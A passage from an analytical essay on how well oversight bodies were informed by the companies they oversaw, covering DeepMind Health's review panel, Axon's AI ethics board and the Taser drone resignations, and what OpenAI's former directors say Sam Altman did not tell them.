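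The panel knew about the Linklaters audit but had not seen the findings when its second report went to press. It could only add a note that Linklaters considered the use of Streams lawful and had identified some improvements. The most detailed legal review of DeepMind's main product therefore played almost no part in that year's scrutiny. The panel's view was limited because the hospital controlled the audit's release. The delay probably did little harm, since the findings broadly agreed with the panel's own legal advice, but it could have mattered a good deal if Linklaters had found something worse.

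Alphabet was a bigger obstacle. The panel postponed its examination of DeepMind Health's business model from 2017 to 2018. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) reported that the published contracts showed the company had done most of its hospital work for free, which made people wonder where the money would come from. The panel had "detailed conversations" with the company about this. It saw no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it read restricted how DeepMind could use the data.

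The reviewers still could not tell the public what the business model was. Their report considers several possibilities, including profits in other countries, a better reputation for Alphabet, more customers for Google's cloud storage and altruism. The reviewers wrote that some of the questions were still open, and if DeepMind Health had not yet decided, executives had nothing to hide and there was no information asymmetry. King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, promised to share the company's ideas "once they're further ahead". That left executives to decide when their ideas were developed enough to share, and by then it might have been too late to change them.

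The panel caught one inconsistency. DeepMind Health's website promised that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a breast-screening project was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers considered the service secure and did not object to it, but they asked the company to explain in plain language what the promise meant and to specify what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet.

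The Independent Review Panel also asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to break its commitments, and whether a new chief executive could drop commitments that went beyond the law. "Could this all be ended?" it wrote. Huppert told Bloomberg that Suleyman had given assurances about independence from Alphabet and Google over data sharing. Huppert wanted those assurances to be binding and public, so that they would still hold after Suleyman's departure.

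Full access to DeepMind Health could not have settled this. Suleyman could truthfully describe his own intentions, but Alphabet's executives could overrule him and had promised the panel nothing. He may not have known what they would decide. Overseers can see all of a subsidiary's files and still not know about the decision that matters most to them, because the parent company will make it.

### The move to Google

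Alphabet's plans for the division became public on 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's second report. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon, and hospitals would keep control of their patients' data. The announcement did not mention the panel.

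The same day, a company spokesperson told the Financial Times that the panel had been a structure for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global effort. The newspaper's story, which BIIA reprinted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent...*, cited a person close to the situation who said the company would wind up the panel. Research Professional News also reported the closure. The transfer was not completed until September 2019, but the reviewers' access had depended on DeepMind Health's willingness to be reviewed. A decision by the owners ended the panel, although the reviewers had recommended finding ways to make such voluntary commitments survive one.

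The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2019 that many of the reviewers felt blindsided and that some had been unable to see the company's full research or strategy. Huppert, however, has said that the reviewers were told a great deal.

Both accounts can be true. The panel read unredacted contracts, letters between DeepMind and the regulators, and detailed security reports. That is a lot of access for outside reviewers, but the documents may not have revealed what Alphabet intended. Huppert, who said he had put in "a huge amount of time" as chair, also saw more of the company than most of his colleagues. He had reached the panel's term limit for chairs by the summer of 2018 and was no longer chair when the transfer was announced, so his experience may be a poor guide to what the remaining members heard that autumn.

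Neither the announcement nor the press reports give the date when DeepMind's executives learned of the plan, so it is unclear whether they withheld it from the panel. If they were already discussing a transfer in June, when the panel asked whether Alphabet could end the arrangement, they left out information on the subject the panel had raised. If Alphabet decided in the autumn, the executives had nothing to disclose in June, and the problem was late notice. The second possibility is at least plausible, because Google had only just hired the health executive David Feinberg, and Hassabis and colleagues said his arrival would speed up the work.

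The transfer revived the argument about DeepMind's promises. Julia Powles, a legal researcher at New York University, told the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent two years promising never to connect people's health data with Google. She considered the promise meaningless without a contract. Huppert was confident that Google would handle the data properly, because the hospitals still controlled it. The hospitals' contracts support him to the extent that they restricted how Google could use the records, whatever the company said in public. They do not resolve Powles's broader complaint that DeepMind had promised separation from Google and patients could not enforce that promise.

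The panel's members had not signed a non-disclosure agreement, which may help explain why they heard so much about contracts and so little about strategy. Suleyman hoped for a "safe space" in which the company could share its mistakes, but the reviewers could legally give anything he told them to a newspaper the next day. Showing them a contract that the company already publishes in redacted form is less risky for executives than showing them an unfinished business plan. A reorganisation inside a listed group is even more sensitive, and companies usually tell very few people about one before announcing it.

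The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. DeepMind Health shared confidential material with the panel, including its correspondence with the regulators. The request for five days' notice shows that it worried about what reviewers might publish, but not that it told them less as a result. Executives also often keep plans from people who have signed non-disclosure agreements. If a reviewer had asked directly in September 2018 whether a transfer was under discussion, DeepMind's answer would have been good evidence either way. There is no public sign that anyone asked. The panel planned a "lessons learned" report that might have settled the matter, but does not seem to have published it.

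A confidentiality agreement would also have had a drawback, because the panel's influence depended on publicity. Reviewers bound to secrecy about the transfer might have learned of it in time but been unable to object publicly. A narrower agreement could have covered specific plans until the company announced them and left the reviewers free to speak about everything else. Axon's ethics board accepted limited non-disclosure agreements of roughly this kind.

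## Axon's promise to consult its ethics board

Axon gave its ethics board a written promise to discuss ethically risky products with members before launch. DeepMind Health's reviewers had no known promise of this kind, so Axon's board had better information rights on paper.

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and evidence software to most American police forces. In 2018 it created an ethics board to advise it on police products that use AI, but gave the board no veto. By June 2019 the board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, regularly attended the meetings.

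### The written terms

At its first meeting, in April 2018, the board drew up six Operating Principles and worded them as commitments from the company. They are attached to the Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon promised to:

- give the board an opportunity to discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, including the most ethical way to build it;
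- keep the board informed about the tools it provides for overseeing how its technologies work and how customers use them;
- explain the logic of its algorithms, what its models are for and how people might misuse them;
- describe the data behind each model and what it had done about possible bias;
- list all the inputs an algorithm uses when it runs;
- describe its measures for data security and privacy.

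Only the first principle deals with timing. It applies "when considering" a new technology, and Axon added that it would discuss ethically troubling products with the board before launching them. Neither phrase sets a number of days, and the principles do not define a launch. Read literally, the promise about launches would allow Axon to raise a product with the board the night before it went on sale. But in 2019 the board's members asked Axon to keep involving them at the earliest possible stage, preferably before it began designing a product, because changes become more expensive later.

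The members signed limited non-disclosure agreements that required them to keep what Axon told them about a product in development confidential until Axon made it public. If Axon never brought the product to market, they had to stay silent about it. They did not need permission to talk to journalists. When they wanted to mention something the agreements arguably covered, Axon allowed it in every case they knew of.

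Some civil rights advocates were reluctant to join the board partly because of these agreements. Board members thought the agreements were worthwhile because they made Axon's staff more willing to talk about unfinished plans. The drone case gives this view some support. Axon told its board about armed drones in 2021, long before announcing them, while several of DeepMind's reviewers, who had signed no such agreement, felt blindsided by the transfer to Google.

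Employees who thought Axon was breaking the principles could take their concerns to Mike Wagers or Tracy Ann Kosa. Wagers was an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command and the company's main contact with the board. Kosa was a board member, so employees could inform the board through her without going through executives. Her role depended on employees coming forward. It was probably better suited to flaws in an algorithm, which engineers may work on for months, than to a chief executive's sudden decision to announce something.

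The board's remit was broad in theory. In April 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups urged it to examine all of Axon's digital products, partly because data from one could be used to develop another. The members decided they had neither the time nor the expertise to vet everything, and concentrated on AI products Axon was considering or developing.

### A year of thorough disclosure

The Axon AI Ethics Board wrote in 2019 that the company had been "fastidious" about the principles. Members had received all the information they asked for. Axon disclosed so much that its presentations took up a large part of the early meetings and left little time for discussion. Members also had too little time to study what they heard. They once learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it.

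The board saw no ill intent in this and attributed it to the usual rush to brief a new body. But the principles specified what Axon had to disclose and not how much time members should get to read it, so the company could comply fully and still leave them unprepared.

Axon responded by scheduling meetings to fit its development timetable and sending papers and short videos in advance. It also asked the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board, and gave it $20,000 towards its costs. The centre drafted the agendas and, when it could, checked Axon's material before the members saw it. Its director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. Campaigners could find no sign that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the kind of support that Axon's part-time advisers received.

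Axon also followed much of the advice it received. In 2019 it agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report*, Axon adopted nearly all the board's ethical recommendations on Fleet 3, its first product that could read licence plates. It also dropped a feature that would have let members of the public send social media posts to the police as evidence.

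### From a police pilot to drones in schools

Dastin and Dave (2022) reported for Reuters, in *Axon halts Taser drone work as most of its ethics panel*, that Axon had been exploring a Taser-firing drone since at least 2016. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, Smith imagined such a drone stopping a gunman at a daycare centre.

In 2021, Axon brought its board a proposal called Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the proposal. The board, with Axon's agreement, considered only the use it found most persuasive, in which police face an armed person who is too dangerous to approach. Axon's Taser had a maximum range of 25 feet and was reliable only at shorter distances, so officers in that position might shoot the person. A drone could get close enough to use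 a Taser instead.

The members designed a pilot before deciding whether to support it. An officer would be unable to fire until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Officers would also have to be at the scene, and legislators would have to approve the drones.

Some members wanted to know whether Tasers lead police to use force more often, so Axon paid a social scientist to review the research. The review found only three studies that could show cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, officers' overall use of force rose by 10% after they received Tasers, and their use of guns did not fall. Overall use of force later declined after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often, but it had not assigned the Tasers at random.

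In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The majority believed that many police departments would not enforce the safeguards, and that departments varied too much in quality for Axon to sell the drones safely. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Friedman said the board never had a chance to explain its reasons to Smith. Smith therefore made his next decision without hearing those reasons and without the board's knowledge.

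On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 31 May an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. The ethics board's members had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). Friedman called an emergency video meeting late that night.

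The members then tried to stop the announcement. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*). The plan was still secret, so the non-disclosure agreements presumably kept members from taking their objections to the press.

Smith announced the plan on the morning of 2 June. Axon (2022) said it had "formally begun development" of the drones and would have a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Axon disclosed in the press release that most of the board had advised against police use of the drones, though Protocol noted that this came about 1,200 words in. Axon also said it had asked the board to reconsider the technology because of the recent shootings. Later that day, after a wave of criticism, Axon tweeted the board's full statement condemning the decision. The company's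 shares rose nearly 6% on the news.

Smith took questions on Reddit on Friday. On Sunday 5 June Wael Abd-Almageed, an engineer on the board, told Reuters that he and eight of the other eleven members were resigning. Axon announced later that day that it was pausing the project. The nine published their reasons on Monday 6 June in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), accusing the company of having "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

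### Short notice, a new proposal and rejected advice

Axon told the board about the school plan late, leaving members two days to respond. They had already spent more than a year on a much narrower plan.

It is less obvious that Axon broke the wording of the Operating Principles. The company had not launched a product, so it could argue that its promise to consult before a launch did not yet apply. But it had also promised a discussion when it was considering a risky technology, and by the time it formally began development, it had already considered whether to do so. Friedman and colleagues believed that Axon had to consult them before making such decisions or announcements. Their reading is better, at least for the 2019 text, though it does not mention announcements.

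Two members told Reuters that Axon had departed from practice by announcing the drones before the board's formal report. However, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the board wrote its report on licence plate readers in response to an announcement that Axon intended to make them. Members may have known about that product in advance, but Axon had not always waited for the board to publish its advice before a product was announced.

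The change from the pilot to a plan for schools was a separate problem. The pilot required an officer at the scene, normally with a view of both the drone and the suspect. In schools, a remote operator would fly the drone with the help of a camera network, and the board had warned Axon for years against persistent surveillance. Members also doubted that the plan could work, because gunmen often wear body armour and could close classroom doors on a drone. They had briefly discussed use in schools but had never evaluated it or proposed safeguards.

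The members' view was limited partly because they had chosen to examine only police use. Starting with the strongest case was reasonable, since most of them ended up rejecting even that. But they had no agreement with Axon to rule out other uses until the board had reviewed them.

Smith would be harder to accuse of omission, because his interest in using drones against mass shootings had been public since 2019. The members did not know that he had decided to act on it, but if he made that decision because of Uvalde, as he said, he kept it from them for a week at most.

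Axon's refusal to follow the vote was a question of power. The resigning members accepted that the company could reject their advice and said that it had done so before. Mecole Jordan-McBride had voted in favour of the pilot, so she cannot have resigned because Axon overruled her. If Smith had heard the board's arguments and then gone ahead with the police pilot, members would have had little basis for saying he had not consulted them. Whether more notice would have changed his mind about schools is a separate question.

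### Smith's defence

Smith said he went public to hear from legislators, school administrators and parents as well as his own advisers. He told Protocol he agreed with the board that Axon had many questions to answer about safety and equity, and said this was "the exact reason" for the announcement. According to the Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he was also "catastrophically disappointed" in the police at Uvalde, who waited more than an hour to move in and kill the gunman.

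He rejected the accusation that Axon was trying to profit from the shootings and said there were much easier ways to make money. Danielle Citron, a law professor who resigned from the board, believed he sincerely wanted fewer people to die from gunfire.

Second, he argued that the drone was only a concept. In a statement that Government Fleet printed after the pause, he called a Taser drone in schools "an idea, not a product". He said the delivery date had expressed what might be possible, and acknowledged that Axon's desire to stop mass shootings had led it to move quickly.

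Smith also said he had deliberately made the board advisory because he wanted it to represent people sceptical of the police. If it could overrule the company, he said, he would have to balance it with members more sympathetic to law enforcement, which would defeat that purpose. He noted that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the drone proposal, and he promised on Reddit that the board would still have a say. After the resignations, he said it was unfortunate that members had left before Axon could hear or address their technical questions.

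The argument about public discussion would be more convincing if Axon had been in a hurry for some practical reason. Friedman asked what the emergency was, since the drones were a couple of years away even on the company's most optimistic timeline. Smith could have spent a few weeks consulting the board and then held the same public discussion.

Describing the drone as an idea also weakens his case, because the principles promised the board a discussion at that stage, while Axon was still considering a technology. And the press release described something more advanced than an idea, since it referred to "formal product development" and gave delivery dates.

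Smith was right that the board had no authority over the company. But the members' complaint was that Axon had broken its promise to consult them, and Axon could have kept that promise without giving them a veto.

The resignations halted the Taser drone project, at least for a while, which the board's vote had not done. By January 2023 Smith was again promoting the drones to teachers and school boards. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, and in September it told The Markup that it was still exploring Taser drones but had none for sale.

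### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in the United States, and it added a British council the following month. The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the U.S. council. Friedman, who had chaired the old board, was an outsider.

Axon describes the council as independent, but *Innovating for a more equitable future* says that the company's Community Impact team "owns the relationship" with it, and Axon's staff page says that the executive Regina Holloway manages the council. The Policing Project wrote the old board's agendas and questioned the company's presentations. If Axon's staff now do this work, the people reporting to the council may also decide what it discusses.

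According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council evaluates "a limited number of early stage products per year". The old board did not examine everything either, and seeing products early is an advantage because Axon can still change them cheaply. Who chooses the products matters more. Under the Operating Principles, Axon had to bring the old board every technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, however many there were. A council that sees only a few products may never hear about the riskiest one.

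That page lists eight American and seven British members. Most are community advocates, criminal justice reformers or academics, and few seem to have a technical background in AI. They may be better than the old board at judging how policing affects communities, but they could find it harder to tell whether Axon's evidence about an algorithm is complete.

In September 2023, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Mentions of the old board, including its reports, also seemed to be gone. Axon did not directly answer when The Markup asked whether the council was advising it on armed drones.

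Axon later published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. It then broadened the series with the 2024 Responsible Innovation Report, which also covers the Community Impact team. These annual reviews carry Axon's name, whereas the old board and the Policing Project wrote their own reports, which criticised the company and gave reasons for their recommendations.

The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder, complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice either. In a proposal asking Axon to stop developing the drones, the foundation also alleged that the company had not sought meaningful input on the school plan from its Community Advisory Coalition or its vice-president of community impact. If so, Smith had bypassed people inside the company as well as the ethics board.

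### Face recognition in Edmonton

In 2025 Axon returned to face recognition on body cameras, which the old board had studied closely. In a 2019 report, the board said that body cameras should not have face recognition until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. The board did not promise to support it even then.

On 2 December 2025, Smith announced a field test with the police in Edmonton, Canada, in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). Up to 50 officers would use the cameras from 3 December until the end of the month, according to CFWE (2025), a local radio station. The software looked for about 7,000 people on a police watch list, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Officers would review the matches later rather than receive alerts on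 the street, according to the digital rights group EFF.

Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council and the Community Impact team. He did not say when the council had offered these insights, what it had advised or whether it had reviewed the Edmonton plan. His wording could describe a detailed review of the test or a general conversation about face recognition months earlier, so it does not establish that Axon consulted the council about Edmonton before the test began.

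The old principles would have entitled an overseer to much more specific information. UNB reported that Axon used another company's face recognition model and declined to say which one. Under the principles, Axon would have had to describe the data used to train it. The supplier might have refused to share this, but then the board would have learned that Axon was testing a model without knowing what data it was trained on. In his post, Smith wrote that the technology has become significantly more accurate, but he gave no error rates by race or gender, which the old board had treated as essential.

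Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, also received late notice of the test. Edmonton's police said they had sent her a privacy assessment, but her office told reporters that it arrived only on the afternoon of the announcement, according to an Edmonton Journal story quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*. The office warned that the trial might end before it finished its review. The police said they did not legally need the commissioner's feedback at this stage, but McLeod disagreed. The police were responsible for the assessment, so the delay is not evidence of how Axon treats its own council.

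Smith called the trial early-stage research and said Axon would apply the lessons to later evaluations, including some in the United States. It is unclear what the trial found or whether the council has seen the results.

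## What OpenAI's directors were not told

Unlike Axon's ethics board, which could only advise the company, OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman. Former directors say he failed to tell them about the launch of ChatGPT, his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that had not gone through a safety review.

### Insiders and outsiders on the board

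In 2022 a nonprofit board had full control of the company that built OpenAI's models. Three of its nine members ran that company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The six outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; the AI investor Shivon Zilis; LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman; and the former congressman Will Hurd. Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left in 2023. Nobody replaced them, according to thezvi's newsletter post on the board's history, *OpenAI #12*, so by November the board had three insiders and three outsiders.

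When former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they therefore mean its outside members. Sutskever, for example, presumably knew that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. He or Brockman could have told the others, but the complaints focus on Altman because reporting to the board was mainly the chief executive's job.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Toner and McCauley gave sworn depositions in 2025, and *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) published excerpts after the court unsealed them. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict against Musk and dismissed his claims. The dismissal does not settle what Altman told his directors, which was a side issue in the case.

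The witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so they had reason to defend that decision. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. But on two of the three matters, OpenAI and Altman have mostly offered explanations and not denied the basic facts.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little fanfare. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. She repeated this under oath in a deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

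She had seen screenshots of the chatbot on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she was used to the board knowing little. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also reported Zilis's testimony that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. She probably meant the outside directors, since Altman was also on the board. Zilis called the matter the first concern about Altman that she raised internally, and Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that the board discussed it at a meeting. McCauley agreed in her deposition that it was one of the incidents behind Altman's dismissal.

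Microsoft heard about ChatGPT before these directors did. OpenAI gave the company a few weeks' notice of the public test, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Business Standard. Microsoft hosted OpenAI's technology and may have needed the notice for practical reasons, but OpenAI's executives evidently knew about the launch early enough to tell the directors too.

The main defence of not telling the board about ChatGPT's launch is that people at OpenAI saw it as a modest "research preview". The Atlantic reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. Some of those who did know bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Five days after the launch, Altman announced that it had a million users. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, has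 also pointed out that developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022.

OpenAI had also already shown the directors a more advanced model, GPT-4, in the summer of 2022. Toner testified that D'Angelo then became more engaged because the technology seemed to be advancing. After that demonstration, an executive might well have assumed that the board would have little interest in a chat interface for an older model. The demonstration also makes it hard to argue that Altman was hiding what OpenAI's technology could do.

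This is a good excuse for failing to predict ChatGPT's popularity, but a weaker one for not telling the directors about the launch. They were responsible for a nonprofit's mission and had an interest in how the public would first encounter its technology. OpenAI was about to offer a general-purpose chatbot free to anyone who signed up, including many people who would never have used a tool for developers.

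OpenAI was also negotiating a $10 billion investment from Microsoft at the time. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that Microsoft had made the investment conditional on OpenAI earning $100 million in revenue. The lawyers had an interest in making OpenAI look commercial, and ChatGPT was free at first. Still, a new public product was at least relevant to the deal.

Executives apparently did not need the directors' approval to launch ChatGPT, so the directors could object in advance only if someone chose to tell them.

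Executives could reasonably have failed to foresee how popular ChatGPT would become, but still have known that directors should not learn about a new public product from Twitter. The omission looks more like carelessness than concealment, since OpenAI announced the product publicly. How careless it was depends partly on what else the board heard that autumn. The omission is hard to explain if executives were briefing directors on much smaller matters, but less striking if the board met rarely and discussed only finance and long-term strategy.

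Toner drew a harsher conclusion, testifying that incidents like this led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after Altman's return, responded to her podcast interview by saying he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues", but he did not dispute her claim about ChatGPT.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

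The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. It opened at the end of 2021 with $175 million, and Microsoft was among its investors, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm, which a company would normally own. But Altman owned the fund, had raised its money from outside investors and made its investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

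In a venture fund, limited partners supply most of the money, and a general partner controls the investments and usually takes a share of the profits. Altman was the general partner. Anyone who arranged the fund's legal structure must have known this, and its large investors probably did too.

The outside directors learned by accident that Altman owned the fund. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to understand the structure better, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. This happened some time before they dismissed him in November 2023, when the fund was almost two years old.

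D'Angelo first asked whether the fund was fair to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund and giving the fund's start-ups engineering help, but any profits might go to other people. Once the directors knew that Altman owned the fund, they also worried that he had not disclosed it. Toner understood an "independent" director to be one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and Altman was supposed to meet that definition, although as chief executive he was not independent in the usual sense.

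Altman testified at the trial that he had held the position temporarily and had never received any money from the fund, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He was the only member of the executive team without equity in OpenAI, and he said that giving the role to anyone else on the team would have had adverse tax consequences. OpenAI had earlier told the news site Axios that his control was temporary and meant only to get the fund running as quickly as possible.

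The speed and tax explanations could both be true, since the executive with the fewest tax complications may also have been the quickest to appoint. "Temporary" is harder to accept without qualification, because Altman's ownership lasted until a regulatory filing of 29 March 2024, more than two years after the fund opened and four months after he returned as chief executive. Control then passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021. By then its gross assets had grown to more than $325 million.

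Venture funds often take years to pay out profits, so the statement that Altman received no money also does not settle whether he was entitled to future profits, which is what mattered to the directors. OpenAI said in 2024 that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. If that is true, Toner was wrong to call his position a "financial stake", although she had good reason to suspect one, given how general partners are usually paid.

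Altman should have disclosed that he owned the fund even if he stood to gain nothing from it. He didn't need to know whether the fund would succeed to see that its investments might benefit from OpenAI's money and staff, and that he controlled both OpenAI and the fund. His explanation makes the omission harder to excuse. If the team made him the owner for tax reasons, someone had thought carefully about who should own the fund, and the directors could have been given the same explanation in 2021.

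Altman also had an obvious occasion to mention it. Toner described several board conversations between the summer of 2022 and April 2023 about which outside interests directors could have. The board decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI. That rule probably allowed Altman's fund, but unless the dinner had already taken place, he attended a discussion of other people's conflicts of interest without mentioning his own.

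The directors could do more when they knew about an executive's financial interest. Zilis testified that she objected to a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She thought OpenAI would be betting heavily on a speculative technology, and she could take the two men's investments into account in judging the proposal. Altman said at the trial that he recuses himself from transactions involving his own investments and leaves the decision to the companies' boards. His recusal protects OpenAI only if its directors know which companies he has invested in.

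### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review some models. According to Microsoft, the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. The review had to come before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which would include adding an OpenAI model to Bing.

In late 2022, people in India encountered an odd chatbot in Bing that called itself Sydney. At least one complained publicly that November, according to Fortune (2023). This was months before Sydney became famous for telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

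Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first detailed public account of a skipped safety review. He said in a 2024 New York Times report that he had heard Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the safety board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

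Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft had previously told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models".

That earlier statement and Kokotajlo's account could both be true, because Microsoft could have started with its own models and switched to GPT-4 two years later. Later testimony contradicts Shaw's denial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. McCauley agreed under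 oath that Altman had failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that was done without joint safety review. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but two sworn accounts support him, so the test probably did use GPT-4.

It is less clear what Altman knew at the time. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a 2025 account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says only that Altman failed to tell the board about the missing approval. thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which is a much more serious accusation. In Kokotajlo's version, Microsoft was responsible for skipping the review. If Altman learned about the skipped review only afterwards, he could not have warned the directors in advance, but he could have told them as soon as he knew.

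McCauley's testimony also does not establish how the outside directors found out. By the time they did, some OpenAI staff already knew, and anyone in India with access to the test could see the chatbot. A director who came across the November complaint would have learned that Bing was behaving strangely. To recognise a problem with safety reviews, the director would also have needed to know which model Bing was using and that nobody had approved it.

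An executive might have considered the test too small to report. Campbell herself said that the model did not pose a huge risk. Microsoft's staff may also have thought that a limited trial was not a release, much as Axon could argue that announcing a drone was not launching one. The safety board was also fairly new, and Toner described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so a missed review may have looked like an ordinary administrative failure.

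Campbell cared about the test mainly because she wanted OpenAI to set a strong precedent and follow its safety procedures reliably before the models became more powerful, rather than because of the danger in India. The directors needed to know about the missed review for the same reason. OpenAI had few formal safety procedures, and its largest partner had apparently ignored one of them. Any executive who knew that should have expected the board to want to know, even if the test harmed nobody.

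### What counts as a major decision

Information is material to an overseer if it could reasonably change how the overseer does its job. American securities law has a similar test for what companies must tell investors. Following the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in Basic v. Levinson, courts assess an uncertain event by considering both how probable it is and how large its effects would likely be. An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effects would be large enough.

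That approach would favour telling the board about ChatGPT. Even if an executive had given it only a one-in-fifty chance of reaching 100 million users and transforming the company, the directors would have wanted to know. But an AI company may have dozens of projects with similar odds. An executive who reported only the likely successes would have left out ChatGPT, while reporting every such project would send the board more notices than it could handle.

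A rule requiring executives to report "major decisions" does not solve this, because they have to judge whether a decision is major before they know its consequences. OpenAI's employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week and underestimated the number at least tenfold. Executives with the same expectations could have followed such a rule in good faith without telling the directors about the launch. The decision's importance was clear after the launch, but by then the directors had read about it on Twitter.

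The fund and the India test show other weaknesses in the rule. Altman would have had to judge whether his ownership of the fund was important, and he could sincerely have considered it a formality. If Microsoft ran the India test without asking OpenAI, OpenAI's executives could say they had no decision to report.

Reporting rules are easier to apply when they describe events that anyone can recognise. OpenAI's board could have required executives to report every public product launch, every legal interest they held in an affiliated fund, and every use of an unreleased model without the required review. Under those rules, Altman would not have had to predict ChatGPT's popularity or decide whether owning the fund was a real conflict of interest.

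Whoever writes such a list still has to choose the right categories. The Deployment Safety Board's triggers depended on a model's capabilities. If the directors had copied them, their rule might have missed ChatGPT, because developers had been using its model family for months. ChatGPT was important because ordinary people could use it so easily, and a list written by AI researchers in 2022 might well have left out ease of use. A broader list would catch more, but it would also give part-time directors more notices to read. Axon's ethics board had this problem in its first year, when the company's presentations left members little time for discussion.

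Omissions that are minor individually can also be material together. Toner said Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). An executive who considers each matter separately may decide every time that it is too minor to report. But the directors were also judging whether they could rely on what executives told them. McCauley told the court that relying on this information was the directors' primary way of overseeing the company, and that they had lost confidence in it.

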